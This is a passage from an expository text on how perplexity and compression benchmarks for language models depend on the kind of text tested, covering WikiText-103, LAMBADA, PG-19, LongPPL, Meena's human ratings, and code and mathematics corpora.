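Research on language models has more often used WikiText-103, which Merity, Xiong and colleagues introduced in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016). Its training set has 103 million words from about 28,500 Wikipedia articles, and its test set has 60 more articles. Wikipedia's editors had rated all of them "good" or "featured", which excludes the mass-produced town articles. Most of the markup is gone too. The score is perplexity per word, regardless of the model's size.

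That makes stored facts far more valuable. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal et al., 2019) demonstrated this by adding a lookup table to a trained model without changing its weights. The table has an entry for each of the 103 million training tokens. Before each prediction, the system finds the stored passages most similar to the current one and raises the probability of the words that followed them. This cut perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 and helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts. Under Mahoney's rules, the table would count toward the total, and it is hundreds of times longer than the test text.

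### Effects of text preparation

WikiText-103 also has an odd format: spaces around punctuation marks, @ signs around hyphens inside words and commas inside numbers, and a placeholder for rare words. A model trained on the corpus learns these conventions, but one trained on ordinary text does not.

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on web pages, excluding Wikipedia. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the placeholder for rare words occurred only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of training text. OpenAI therefore wrote programs that turn such test corpora back into something close to normal text. Because the conversion is reversible, the probability of the normal text still gives a valid score for the original. The conversion improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

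| Test corpus | Unit | Best earlier model | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiText-103 | perplexity | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| enwik8 | bits per byte | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| One Billion Word | perplexity | 21.8 | 42.2 |

GPT-2 beat the previous record on WikiText-103 by only 0.8 points. If the conversion helped there by even the smallest reported amount, GPT-2 would have missed the record without it.

The conversion could not restore the original sentence order of the One Billion Word corpus, a collection of news text that Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013 with its sentences shuffled. A pronoun may refer to someone named in a sentence that is now millions of words away, and the ability to follow a story over several pages does not improve a model's score. GPT-2's perplexity on the corpus was twice that of the best earlier model. Radford and colleagues attribute this to both the shuffling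 and the corpus's size, since the earlier model had trained on the corpus's large training set and GPT-2 had not.

Even harmless-looking preparation can change how compressors rank. When Mahoney cleaned the Wikipedia text, he put everything in lower case and spelled out the digits, so that "20" became "two zero". The compressor ppmonstr reduced 100 million bytes of raw text to 19.23 million, beating the compressor slim at 19.26 million. On the same amount of clean text, slim won by 18.42 million to 18.65 million. Their order also flipped on the full file. Cleaning helped weak compressors most. It shrank gzip's output by 9% but paq8h's by only 1%, apparently because paq8h already handled the clutter well.

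### What an encyclopedia leaves out

An encyclopedia contains little that a reader has to work out step by step. Wikipedia's policies exclude how-to guides, most of its sentences state facts that would make sense in a different order, and proofs and worked examples are a small part of the whole. A model also seldom has to infer what people want from what they do, as it might with a novel, because an article that says a minister resigned will usually give the reason.

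Conversation is rarer still. Neither "I" nor "you" is among the 100 most common words and symbols in enwik9, which do include "timestamp" and "username". This matters for Mahoney's argument that good enough compression amounts to AI, which depends on conversation. He reasons that if a machine knew the probability of every possible string, it could take any question, work out how probable each answer was, and reply just as a person would. But the benchmark only tests the probabilities of strings that occur in an encyclopedia, where people rarely ask each other questions.

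## What fiction and conversation reward

Novels and conversation show people wanting things, talking to each other and reacting to what has just happened, much of which an encyclopedia leaves out. Both are also harder to predict than an encyclopedia. An article about a town has to give its population, but a novelist can open the next chapter with a funeral, a letter or the weather, and the earlier pages don't determine which. A new character needs a name, and until it appears a model can only spread its probability over thousands of names. Someone who asks a friend about the weekend may get a story, a complaint or just "fine". Most of these choices contribute to the entropy floor and don't help to rank models. Slang does help, because a model with more recent or more informal training data can predict it better.

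Many other words depend on what came before. Once a name has appeared, it will probably come up again, and a model that tracks which characters are present can often predict which name comes next. If a character gives away her horse in one scene, she will have to walk in the next. In conversation, a question makes some answers much more likely than others. Zhong and colleagues measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token on stories from Reddit, but that figure averages over both the free choices and the predictable words. Researchers have had to separate the two to find out whether a model follows the story.

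### LAMBADA

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, did this by selecting passages from novels. They started with the Book Corpus, a collection of unpublished novels, so that neither people nor models could rely on already knowing the book. Each passage has a few sentences of context, 4.6 on average, and a final sentence with its last word missing. They then filtered the passages in four steps:

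1. Discard the passage if any of four simple language models gave the missing word a probability of 0.00175 or more.
2. Show the whole passage to one person, and keep it only if that person guesses the exact word.
3. Repeat this with a second person.
4. Show only the final sentence to up to ten other people, with three guesses each, and keep the passage only if they all fail.

About one passage in 25 survived the three human steps, which left 10,022 passages at an average cost of $1.24 each. Step 2 removed about 85% of the passages that reached it. In other words, even with the whole passage, a reader usually couldn't name the exact word. (The requirement was strict, since a good synonym counted as wrong, and step 1 had already removed the easy words.)

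In one of the surviving passages, the narrator sits under a tree with a breakfast of buttered toast, fruit and cold water. It ends "It almost made up for the lack of", and the missing word is "coffee". In another, a woman tells a man with a cigarette that he only has to click the shutter, and he then takes the camera. The final sentence alone would allow hundreds of endings.

In more than 80% of the passages that survived the filter, the missing word or another form of it occurs earlier in the passage, compared with less than 15% of the passages that people were shown. Names make up 48% of the missing words, common nouns 37%, and verbs only about 8%. LAMBADA therefore mostly tests whether a model can keep track of characters and objects, and much less whether it can tell what will happen next. Paperno and colleagues suggest that this may be because people find events harder to predict.

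They also drew about 5,000 unfiltered passages from the same novels and tested the same models on both sets. The table shows two of the models. The LSTM is a type of neural network that was common before the Transformer. The other model predicts each word from the few words before it, and has a cache that raises the probability of words from the current passage.

| Model | Accuracy, unfiltered | Accuracy, LAMBADA | Perplexity, unfiltered | Perplexity, LAMBADA |
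| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 21.9% | 0% | 149 | 5,357 |
| Short-context model with cache | 19.1% | 0.1% | 270 | 768 |

The LSTM clearly outperformed the cache model on ordinary passages but did clearly worse on LAMBADA. Both sets came from the same books, so LAMBADA's filtering alone reversed the ranking. The cache helps on LAMBADA because the answer is usually somewhere in the passage. However, choosing a random capitalized word from the passage was 7.3% accurate, better than either model.

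The near-zero scores partly follow from the design, as Paperno and colleagues acknowledge, because step 1 removed every passage that similar models could handle. The scores also predate the Transformer, so they are weak evidence about current models. The passages average only 75 tokens, so LAMBADA tests memory over a paragraph, which is far shorter than a novel.

### PG-19

*Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (Rae, Potapenko and colleagues, 2019) introduced PG-19, a corpus of whole books for testing longer memory. It contains 28,752 books from before 1919, taken from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. The books average 69,000 words, compared with 3,600 for an article in WikiText-103 and 27 for a sentence in the One Billion Word corpus. The test set has 100 books.

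PG-19 keeps every rare word and lets each model use its own tokenizer. To make the scores comparable, Rae and colleagues divide by a fixed number of words:

perplexity per word = exp(total loss in nats / number of words in the test set)

"Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling" reports perplexity per word, which, like bits per byte, allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. On PG-19, a collection of books from Project Gutenberg, the paper's model scored 33.6 and a Transformer-XL scored 36.3. The paper's model stores older text in a condensed form, while the Transformer-XL discards it. The same design scored 17.1 on WikiText-103. Its scores equal 5.1 bits per word for the books and 4.1 for Wikipedia, although WikiText-103 replaces its rarest words with a placeholder, which makes it easier to predict.

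PG-19 became a standard test of long-context ability, meaning the use of information from far back in a text, because books are long and connected, so a model that uses more of the preceding text should predict them better. How well this works depends on what is in the books. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021), Sun, Krishna and colleagues classified 49 of the 50 books in the validation set, which is held out for developers to use during training. Of these, 30 were non-fiction and 31 were discontinuous works, such as magazines, textbooks and collections of short stories. Since 25 were both, only 13 of the 49 were continuous works of fiction.

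They left out the fiftieth book, an annotated edition of *The Canterbury Tales*. Its notes and poem had become so mixed during preparation that the text was unreadable. Perplexity had been about 10 points higher on the validation set than on the test set, and removing this book cut the difference to about 3.

### How much distant text helps

Sun and colleagues then measured how much a model gains from text that is far away. They used the Routing Transformer, which had the best published score on PG-19 and could read 8,192 tokens at once. For each of 220,000 tokens, they varied the amount of preceding text and recorded the loss. Overall perplexity stopped improving at about 2,000 tokens, which is only a few pages. Some smaller groups of tokens continued to benefit:

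- Tokens that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, such as the name of a character who returns after a long absence, improved all the way to 8,000 tokens. They made up about a tenth of the sample.
- The later pieces of words that the tokenizer had split, such as "cade" and "ro" in "Trocadero", improved up to about 5,000 tokens.
- Rare tokens improved slightly, from a perplexity of about 1,200 to 1,180 at 5,000 tokens, but then got worse again.

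Fiction and continuous books also gained more from longer context than the others, up to about 5,000 tokens. But the model seemed to use distant text in shallow ways, such as numbering chapters. In the novel *Keith of the Border*, changing "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V" some 2,300 tokens back raised its loss on the next chapter's number by more than 10. Shuffling the distant words, or replacing them with text from another book, hardly changed the overall perplexity. Distant text also did not help on tasks that involved predicting whole sentences.

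On PG-19, the Routing Transformer beat a simpler model that used only nearby text in each layer. The margin was about the same whether both models had a little context or a lot, so much of the Routing Transformer's better score came from predicting words from the text just before them, even though the benchmark was supposed to measure long memory.

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a 2018 result by Sharan and colleagues that gives a mathematical reason to expect small average gains from longer context. If the past of a text carries only limited information about its future, the gains from each extension of the context have to shrink, because otherwise they would add up to more than that limit. A fact from chapter 1 may be essential for predicting one word in chapter 20 but no help with the thousands of words around it.

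Later models use distant text more than the Routing Transformer did. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) tested three of them, and perplexity fell steadily as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost every setting, doubling the context improved predictions for more than 40% of tokens and worsened them for a smaller share. Sun and colleagues' flat curve was therefore partly due to the limitations of models from 2021.

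Even so, a lower average doesn't show that a model can find and use a particular fact. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) lists three research groups that compared models' perplexity on long texts with how well the models understood those texts and found no correlation. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found that neither loss during pretraining nor loss while extending a model to longer texts tracked its long-context ability.

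### Scoring only the key tokens

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* that the failure comes from the choice of tokens to average, not from log loss itself. They used LongEval, a benchmark in which a model reads a long list of labeled lines and has to report the number in one of them. When the list grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of one model, CLEX-7B, fell from 82% to 24%. Its perplexity on the number rose from 1.31 to 2.59, while its perplexity on the rest of the answer, which only repeats the wording of the question, stayed between 2.1 and 2.3.

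Ordinary text has no answer key to identify such tokens, so Fang and colleagues use a strong model to find them. It predicts every token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only about the last 4,096 tokens:

gain = ln P(token | all preceding text) − ln P(token | recent text only)

A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

- gain > 2, which means that the distant text made the token at least 7.4 times as probable;
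- ln P(token | all preceding text) > −2, which means that its final probability was above 13.5%.

The second condition excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the distant text. In a constructed example, a story begins by introducing a dog named Buddy. Much later, the name has a probability of 0.8 with the full story and 0.1 without the beginning. The gain is ln 8, or 2.08, so "Buddy" is a key token.

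The model under test is then scored on the n key tokens alone, with p₁ to pₙ as the probabilities it gives them:

LongPPL = exp(−(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ))

Fang and colleagues computed this score for nine models on 50 long US government reports and compared it with three task benchmarks. LongBench has varied tasks, such as answering questions about documents and summarizing them, while RULER has artificial tasks. A perfect match would again be −1. Their paper gives two slightly different values for ordinary perplexity, and the table includes both.

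| Task benchmark | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL | LongPPL, tokens chosen by an 8B model | LongPPL without the second condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongBench | −0.11 or −0.18 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.34 |
| LongEval | 0.24 or 0.31 | −0.86 | −0.89 | −0.03 |
| RULER | 0.27 or 0.33 | −0.84 | −0.90 | 0.11 |

The model that picks the key tokens can be fairly small, as the fourth column shows, but it can't be the model under test. When each model chose its own key tokens, all nine got similar scores, between 1.64 and 1.92. A model that can't use distant text will not mark the tokens that require it, so its score leaves out those harder tokens.

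These correlations probably exaggerate the failure of ordinary perplexity. Fang and colleagues calculated it per token, although the nine models don't all use the same tokenizer. The four highest perplexities belong to Qwen, Phi-3 and Yi models, which have larger vocabularies than the Mistral and Llama 2 models and so tend to use longer tokens. Bits per byte would have been a fairer comparison. But differences between tokenizers can't explain the whole failure. Yarn-7B, a version of Mistral 7B adapted for longer texts, uses the same tokenizer as Mistral 7B. Its ordinary perplexity was slightly better than a standard Mistral 7B's (4.17 against 4.25), but its LongPPL was much worse (3.67 against 2.68).

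Researchers still use LongPPL, and their data show that key tokens are rare. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), key tokens make up 1.42% of the tokens in 10,000 government reports. If a model's loss on every key token rose by one nat, its average loss would rise by only 0.014 nats, which a small improvement on other tokens could hide. Having few key tokens also makes the score unstable on some texts. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips documents with fewer than ten key tokens because they sometimes produced extremely high values.

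The correlations were measured on government reports and might differ on novels. Some indirect evidence suggests that PG-19's books contain useful key tokens. Fang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further on these books, once with the ordinary loss and once with extra weight on tokens that distant text made easier to predict. After 200 steps, the second version scored 46% on LongEval, against 24% for the first. On LongBench, whose tasks are more realistic, it was ahead by only 28.2 to 26.9.

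LongPPL is also not a general replacement for ordinary perplexity. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared different ways of writing out the steps of a solution. In that comparison, LongPPL had a correlation of about 0.6, lower than ordinary perplexity's 0.82, probably because the texts were too short for distant context to matter.

### Subtitles, chat logs and forum threads

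People rarely write down their conversations, so a test corpus has to use a substitute, and film subtitles are a common one. They are plentiful and well spelled, but screenwriters invented the dialogue, so subtitles partly test how well a model predicts fiction. Subtitle files also usually leave out who is speaking and what is on the screen. A line such as "Put it down!" may be easy to predict for a viewer who can see a gun, but not for a model that has only the words.

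Chat logs record real exchanges, with names, times, typing errors and abbreviations. Messages are short, and two conversations may overlap in the same channel. A model scores better if it can predict current slang, track who is replying to whom, and predict the timestamp format. Forum threads have a title and longer posts, which make the topic much clearer. They are closer to essays and reward factual knowledge more. Posters often quote earlier messages, and a model that can copy will predict a quotation almost perfectly.

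These differences follow from the formats. Measuring how much they change a ranking would require scoring the same models on all three, with speaker labels and quotations treated the same way.

### Meena and human ratings

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) compared perplexity on conversation with people's opinions of the conversation. It describes Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion weights. Meena was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations to predict each message from up to seven messages before it.

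Meena's developers removed messages with links, messages from accounts with "bot" in their names, anything repeated more than 100 times, text that a classifier flagged as offensive, and quoted copies of the previous message. These filters affect perplexity because quotations and repeated messages are easy to predict, while web addresses are hard. Meena's test perplexity of 10.2 per token was therefore measured on a cleaned-up version of social media.

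For the human ratings, paid workers judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would fit almost anything, while a remark about Roger Federer is specific. The final score is the average of the two percentages. Specificity is necessary because a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, compared with 62% for Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. The program's final score was 35%, and DialoGPT's was 51%.

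Adiwardana and colleagues trained several versions of Meena that differed in size, design and amount of training, and rated them in two tests. In the first, each version replied to the same 1,477 short conversations. In the second, workers chatted freely with each version in 100 conversations of 14 to 28 turns. Perplexity accounted for 94% of the variation in ratings in the first test and 93% in the second. The best version scored 72% in free conversation, compared with 86% for people talking to each other.

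This is a strong result, but every version learned from the same data and produced its replies by the same method. The study therefore shows that perplexity can rank similar chatbots, but not that it would correctly rank chatbots from different companies. Adiwardana and colleagues point out that the 1,477 fixed conversations were mostly social and left out arithmetic and harder factual questions, and that the free chats may have been too short to cover deeper topics.

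The method of choosing replies also affected Meena's score. Meena normally generated 20 candidates and used the most probable one, which raised its score by about 10 points compared with generating a single reply. But searching systematically for the most probable reply made it dull. When asked why it liked the ocean, it produced several variations on not liking the ocean but loving it. Adiwardana and colleagues later adjusted the random sampling and added a rule against repeating earlier turns. These changes raised the score from 72% to 79%, halving the gap to the human level, without changing perplexity.

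### Why this may not hold for assistants

Meena's training task and its test were nearly the same. It learned to write what a person on social media would write next, and the raters wanted replies like a person's. Developers train current assistants further, on instructions and rewards, for the different goal of giving helpful answers. In one reply about the ocean, Meena said that it had moved to Hawaii a year ago and was studying marine biology. A stranger online could plausibly write that, and it is specific, but an assistant should give it a very low probability because it is false.

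Training of this kind can therefore make an assistant's perplexity on social media text worse while making people like its answers more. Measuring the base model avoids that problem, but the base model is not the one people talk to. The people who rated Meena, by contrast, talked to the same model whose perplexity was measured.

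## What code and mathematics reward

Code compresses into fewer bits than prose. Llama 2 70B used little more than half as many bits per character for Python as for web pages. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained models on public code from GitHub and tested them on 6.3 million tokens of private company code. One model with 2.3 billion weights reached a log loss of 0.254, or a perplexity of 1.29.

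Luo and colleagues attribute this to strict syntax, keywords, standard templates and common idioms. Programmers also reuse the names they have defined, indent by fixed rules, and copy the same license notices and imports into many files.

It is unclear how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable. Luo and colleagues fitted two formulas for how the loss falls as models and training data grow. Both matched the results to within about 1%, but one implies an unavoidable loss of 0.22 nats per token, which would be most of the remaining loss, while the other implies practically none.

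### A short function, token by token

This Python function computes the average speed over a list of trips. It relies on an earlier definition in the file, which gives each trip a distance, a number of hours, and a mark for whether it is finished.

```
def average_speed(trips):
    distance = 0
    hours = 0
    for trip in trips:
        if trip.finished:
            distance += trip.distance
            hours += trip.hours
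    if hours == 0:
        return None
    return distance / hours
```

| Tokens | Difficulty | What a model needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| indentation within a block, colons, brackets, `in trips` | nearly certain | Python's syntax and the text so far |
| `+= trip.hours` | nearly certain | the pattern of the line above |
| `average_speed`, `trips` | hard | mostly free choices by the programmer, so they add to the floor |
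| `finished` | hard | understanding that unfinished trips would distort the average |
| `if hours == 0` | hard | seeing that a division is coming and could fail |
| `None` | fairly hard | partly a free choice, since returning 0 or raising an error would also be reasonable |
| `/` | depends on the model | knowing that speed is distance divided by time |

Suppose the function has 50 tokens, and a model gives 40 of them a probability of 99% and the other ten a probability of 10%. The 40 easy tokens take 0.6 bits in total to encode, and the ten hard ones take 33.2. Doubling the probability of each hard token would remove 10 bits, while raising every easy one to 99.9% would remove only half a bit. Once models have learned the syntax, nearly all the differences between their scores come from the hard tokens.

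The easy tokens still affect the score, because they add to the length of the file. A quarter of this function's 243 bytes are spaces for indentation. Replacing every four spaces with a tab would shrink the file to 198 bytes, but encoding it would take about the same number of bits, so its bits per byte would rise by 23%. This doesn't matter when comparing two models on the same file, but it is one more reason not to compare a model's score on code with its score on prose.

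Some of the hard tokens matter far more than their effect on the score suggests. If the correct symbol is `/` and a model gives it a probability of 30%, but gives `*` a probability of 60%, the correct symbol adds only 1.7 bits, about half as much as one of the ten hard tokens above. But if the model wrote the function itself, it would most likely choose `*`, which would make the function useless.

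Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, measured how well low perplexity identifies programs that work. They had models reconstruct source code from compiled programs, generating 100 candidates for each. On one benchmark, choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity gave a working program 73% of the time, compared with 68% for a random choice and 93% for a perfect one. This was only about a fifth of the possible improvement over random choice. In another of the four setups, perplexity did no better than chance.

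### Where the hard tokens are

Older code completion models already predicted punctuation much more accurately than names. *Multi-task Learning based Pre-trained Language Model for Code Completion* (2020) compared two models on Java. The first got 90% of punctuation and 42% of names right, and the second got 87% and 48%. Punctuation and names each made up about 30% of the tokens. A test with a larger share of punctuation would favor the first model, although developers gain little from having brackets completed.

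Names in code are hard to predict even for a model that is given the compiled program. In Mächtle and colleagues' tests, the model's first guess was the correct token for 76% of names, compared with 88% of brackets, commas and similar symbols. Compiling a program discards most of its names, so the model has to guess them.

*Hot or Cold?* (2023) found that high-loss tokens often come at the start of a block of code, where the programmer decides what happens next. *EARL* (2025) studied generated code in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. It measured entropy, which is how uncertain a model is before it chooses a token. Over 80% of the tokens had an entropy below 0.15, and a small minority were above 0.6. Words such as `if`, which open a condition, were among the uncertain ones, while `end` was nearly certain. Entropy on a model's own output isn't the same as loss on code that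 people wrote, but both results fit the example above.

### Bits per character and programming tasks

If the hard tokens require understanding, a model that predicts code well should also be good at programming. Huang and colleagues found a linear relationship between bits per character on Python code and average scores on three Python benchmarks. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the comparison with newer code models and found no clear correlation. They suspected the benchmark scores were the problem, because the benchmarks covered one language and one kind of task, and developers had obtained the scores in inconsistent ways. So they built new test corpora and a broader set of tasks.

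The first corpus is the private company code that Luo and colleagues also used. Xuyang and colleagues removed short files, copyright headers and repositories with a lot of synthetic data. They then had a language model check the syntax and three senior developers review the result.

They made the second corpus from public code:

1. Collect GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, after the models' training data ended.
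2. Remove everything that isn't code, as well as duplicates and near-duplicates, because a new repository can contain old code.
3. Check that the code compiles, and apply simple quality rules, such as one on the length of comments.
4. Sample the files so that the most common languages don't take over.

This corpus was filtered with fixed rules because a language model might have favored text that suits its own family of models. It contains 3,900 files and 17.2 million characters. Python makes up 41% of the characters, Java 12%, JavaScript 11%, Go 9% and R 8%. The rest is HTML, C++, C and the database query language SQL.

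The tasks come from nine benchmarks. The models had to write code in Python and other languages, write SQL queries, repair faulty programs, explain code, and work out a function's inputs or outputs without running it. Generation, repair, explanation and reasoning each count for a quarter of the total score.

Base models often fail such tests for trivial reasons, such as leaving a placeholder where the answer should be. Xuyang and colleagues therefore briefly trained every model further on 4,995 examples in the format of the benchmarks. To avoid teaching the models anything new, they drew the examples from sources that were probably already in the models' training data. They stopped once no more than 1% of a model's answers on a Python benchmark were empty. This training reduced StarCoder2-3B's empty answers on that benchmark from 136 to one.

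With these changes, bits per character again tracked the task scores, but on a logarithmic scale:

log(task score) = a − b × (bits per character)

The correlation was −0.956 on both corpora, across models from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. Under the formula, each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the task score by the same factor. If one reduction raises the score from 20% to 30%, the next one of the same size raises it to 45%. No score can exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten for stronger models.

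Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier straight line was a short section of this curve. On their public corpus, a straight-line fit had twice the error of a logarithmic fit (0.115 against 0.057), though they don't state whether both errors are on the same scale. The new benchmarks and the formatting training may have helped restore the relationship as much as the logarithm did, since the comparison that failed used neither.

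The relationship was also weaker for single tasks. Repair varied most because it had few test cases and they were difficult. On McEval, the benchmark that covers the most languages, some Qwen models filled their answers with repetition and stray characters and fell to single-digit scores. OpenCoder's 1.5-billion-weight model also beat its 8-billion-weight model there, solely because it did better on C and C++. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that bits per character can't yet replace the benchmarks.

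### What a different language mix might change

Every model in this study predicted the same files, received the same formatting examples, and gave ten answers per question with the same settings. The models differed in training data, tokenizer and context window. Context window size probably mattered little on the public corpus, since its files average about 4,400 characters.

The two corpora offer a rough test of whether the mix of programming languages matters. SQL makes up 4% of the characters in the public corpus but 0.03% of the tokens in the private one, and the shares for C++ are 5% and 0.66%. The correlation was the same on both, which suggests that the overall result doesn't depend on one particular mix. But a wide range of model sizes makes a high correlation easier to get, and two models of similar quality could still swap ranks if the share of Python changed.

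Xuyang and colleagues also tested Python and SQL separately, using only the code and benchmarks for each language. The Python results fitted the curve well, but the SQL results did not. They attribute the poor SQL fit to the models' training data, which centers on Python and leaves the models with uneven SQL skills.

Programming languages also differ in how predictable they are. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on one language at a time. The loss per token was about 0.34 for C#, 0.38 for Rust, 0.42 for Go, 0.53 for JavaScript and 0.75 for Python. They attribute the differences to the stricter rules of C# and Rust, where programmers have to declare what type of value each variable holds. These declarations make the code that follows easier to predict but add tokens, so a lower loss per token doesn't mean that a whole program takes fewer bits in C#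 than in Python.

### Papers, worked solutions and generated arithmetic

"Mathematics" can refer to at least three kinds of test text, and they reward different things.

Research papers are mostly prose and formulas, with markup for the symbols. A model scores better if it has learned the notation, the standard definitions and the way mathematicians phrase theorems. Authors leave out routine calculations and are largely free to choose what to prove. Huang and colleagues used text of this kind.

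Much of a worked solution repeats numbers and expressions from the problem, which are easy to predict. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy of tokens in a model's written reasoning. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and these often included parts of mathematical expressions. The most uncertain 20% were above 0.67, and many of them were words such as "however", "since" and "thus", which set the direction of the argument.

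Generated arithmetic comes from a program that prints random sums, such as:

48371 + 29846 = 78217

The two numbers on the left are random, so no model can predict them. Each is one of 90,000 five-digit numbers and takes at least 16.5 bits to encode. A model that can add needs no more bits for the answer, while one that guesses the five digits at random needs another 16.6. The line has 22 bytes, including the line break, so the first model needs 1.50 bits per byte and the second 2.25.

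Even a model that adds perfectly would therefore score almost three times as high on this text as Llama 2 70B does on web pages. Addition is a much easier skill than writing a web page, but the random digits make the lowest possible score very high. However, the whole difference between the two models' scores comes from their skill at addition, while differences on papers or solutions rarely come entirely from the skill being tested.

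### Low perplexity on hard mathematics

*Mixture-of-Skills* (Wu, Vu and colleagues, 2024) provides an example of the opposite case, in which a text is easy to predict but the skill is hard. The study measured three models' perplexity on the answers in four sets of questions, before and after training each model on all four sets. The mathematics set consists of worked solutions, and another covers many small language tasks.

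| Answers | Qwen1.5 0.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 4.2, then 2.9 | 5.9, then 2.3 | 5.7, then 2.9 |
| Medicine | 8.4, then 4.5 | 8.6, then 3.0 | 5.9, then 2.5 |
| General conversation | 6.1, then 4.0 | 9.7, then 3.5 | 4.3, then 2.5 |
| Language tasks | 37.7, then 8.0 | 49.3, then 4.8 | 29.8, then 4.2 |

Mathematics had the lowest perplexity for Qwen and Gemma, though not for Llama. For those two models, perplexity also fell by the smallest percentage on mathematics. Qwen's fell by 30%, compared with 79% on the language tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that mathematics is hard to learn despite its low perplexity, and that perplexity is a poor measure of difficulty for formulas and code.

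The small improvement is weak evidence for this, because perplexity on mathematics may have started closer to the lowest value it could reach. The answers to the language tasks average only ten words, so much of their high initial perplexity probably came from uncertainty about what form the answer should take.

The test scores in the same study are more convincing. After similar training, versions of Llama 3 8B solved between 41% and 52% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, but only about 10% of the competition problems in MATH. A model could therefore have a perplexity of about 3 on worked solutions and still fail about nine in ten competition problems.

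A perplexity test always gives the model the correct text up to the current token. Even if the model would have gotten the second step of a solution wrong, it predicts the third from the correct second step. When it solves a problem by itself, it has to build on its own earlier steps, including any mistakes. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of getting through 20 steps without an error.

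### Does predicting code stand for reasoning?

To predict what a program does next, a model plausibly has to keep track of values, follow conditions and notice what could go wrong, and these skills should be useful outside programming.

Experiments on training data partly support this. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained six models with 470 million weights on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up between 0% and 100% of the mix. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks of reasoning in ordinary language, such as completing sentences and drawing inferences. The model with 25% code did best, scoring 3.4% higher than the one without code. Reasoning scores held up until code reached 75% of the mix, and then got much worse. The model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the one without code.

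Factual knowledge fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. Programming performance improved steadily, and the code-only model scored 2.6 times as high as the one with 25% code.

The code-only model is a counterexample to the general claim that code prediction indicates reasoning ability. It was the best of the six models at programming and would almost certainly have had the lowest loss on code, but it was the worst at reasoning in ordinary language. Code prediction can indicate reasoning ability only among models that have also learned enough ordinary language.

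Within that limit, code seems to teach something general. In another of Aryabumi and colleagues' experiments, a model trained first on code and then mostly on text did 8.8% better at reasoning than a model trained on the same total amount of data, all of it text. Models with 2.8 billion weights showed the same general pattern.

The kind of code also mattered. Replacing 10% of the code in a code-only training set with verified Python problems improved reasoning by 9% and programming by 45%. Replacing 20% with markup such as HTML improved reasoning by 2.8% but made programming 15.7% worse.

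In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) found gains in a narrower set of skills. They trained models with 374 million weights, either replacing text with code or adding code while keeping the amount of text constant. In both cases, more code helped with arithmetic and with translating sentences into logical formulas. When code replaced text, arithmetic was best at 40% to 50% code. More code made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, at general knowledge, and at working out what a speaker is implying. These losses appeared even when the amount of text stayed the same, so having less text doesn't fully explain them.

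Petty and colleagues found that more code made these models better at putting the right words in the right places in a formula. It made little difference to whether the formulas were well formed, which they tested by checking whether the parentheses balanced. This suggests that the benefit came from the harder part of code, and not from the syntax that makes most of its tokens easy to predict.

*Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) also finds that models learn more from some code than from other code. In 83% of experiments, models trained further on code of a suitable length or complexity reasoned better than those trained on a diverse mix. Some of that advantage may come from picking the best of several length or complexity ranges. These experiments all varied the training code, however, and code that is good for training is not necessarily good for testing. A model might learn a lot from varied,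 difficult programs, but they would still be a poor test of reasoning if much of their difficulty came from arbitrary names.

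## Familiarity with a kind of text and general ability

A model may predict Python well because it is stronger in general or because it trained on a lot of Python. A low loss on any domain can have either explanation. Familiarity means the training data contained much text like the test text, so the model has learned its vocabulary, format and usual content. In the extreme case, the training data contained the test text itself. General ability means the model is also better at predicting kinds of text it has rarely seen, perhaps because it is larger or was trained for longer.

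A single corpus gives one number per model, which can't separate two causes. Several domains give more to go on. Suppose three models have these scores in bits per byte (the figures are invented):

| Model | Encyclopedia | News | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| F | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| G | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

F appears to be a stronger model than G, because it beats E by 0.05 in every column. G has the best score on code, but it beats E only there, probably because it trained on more code.

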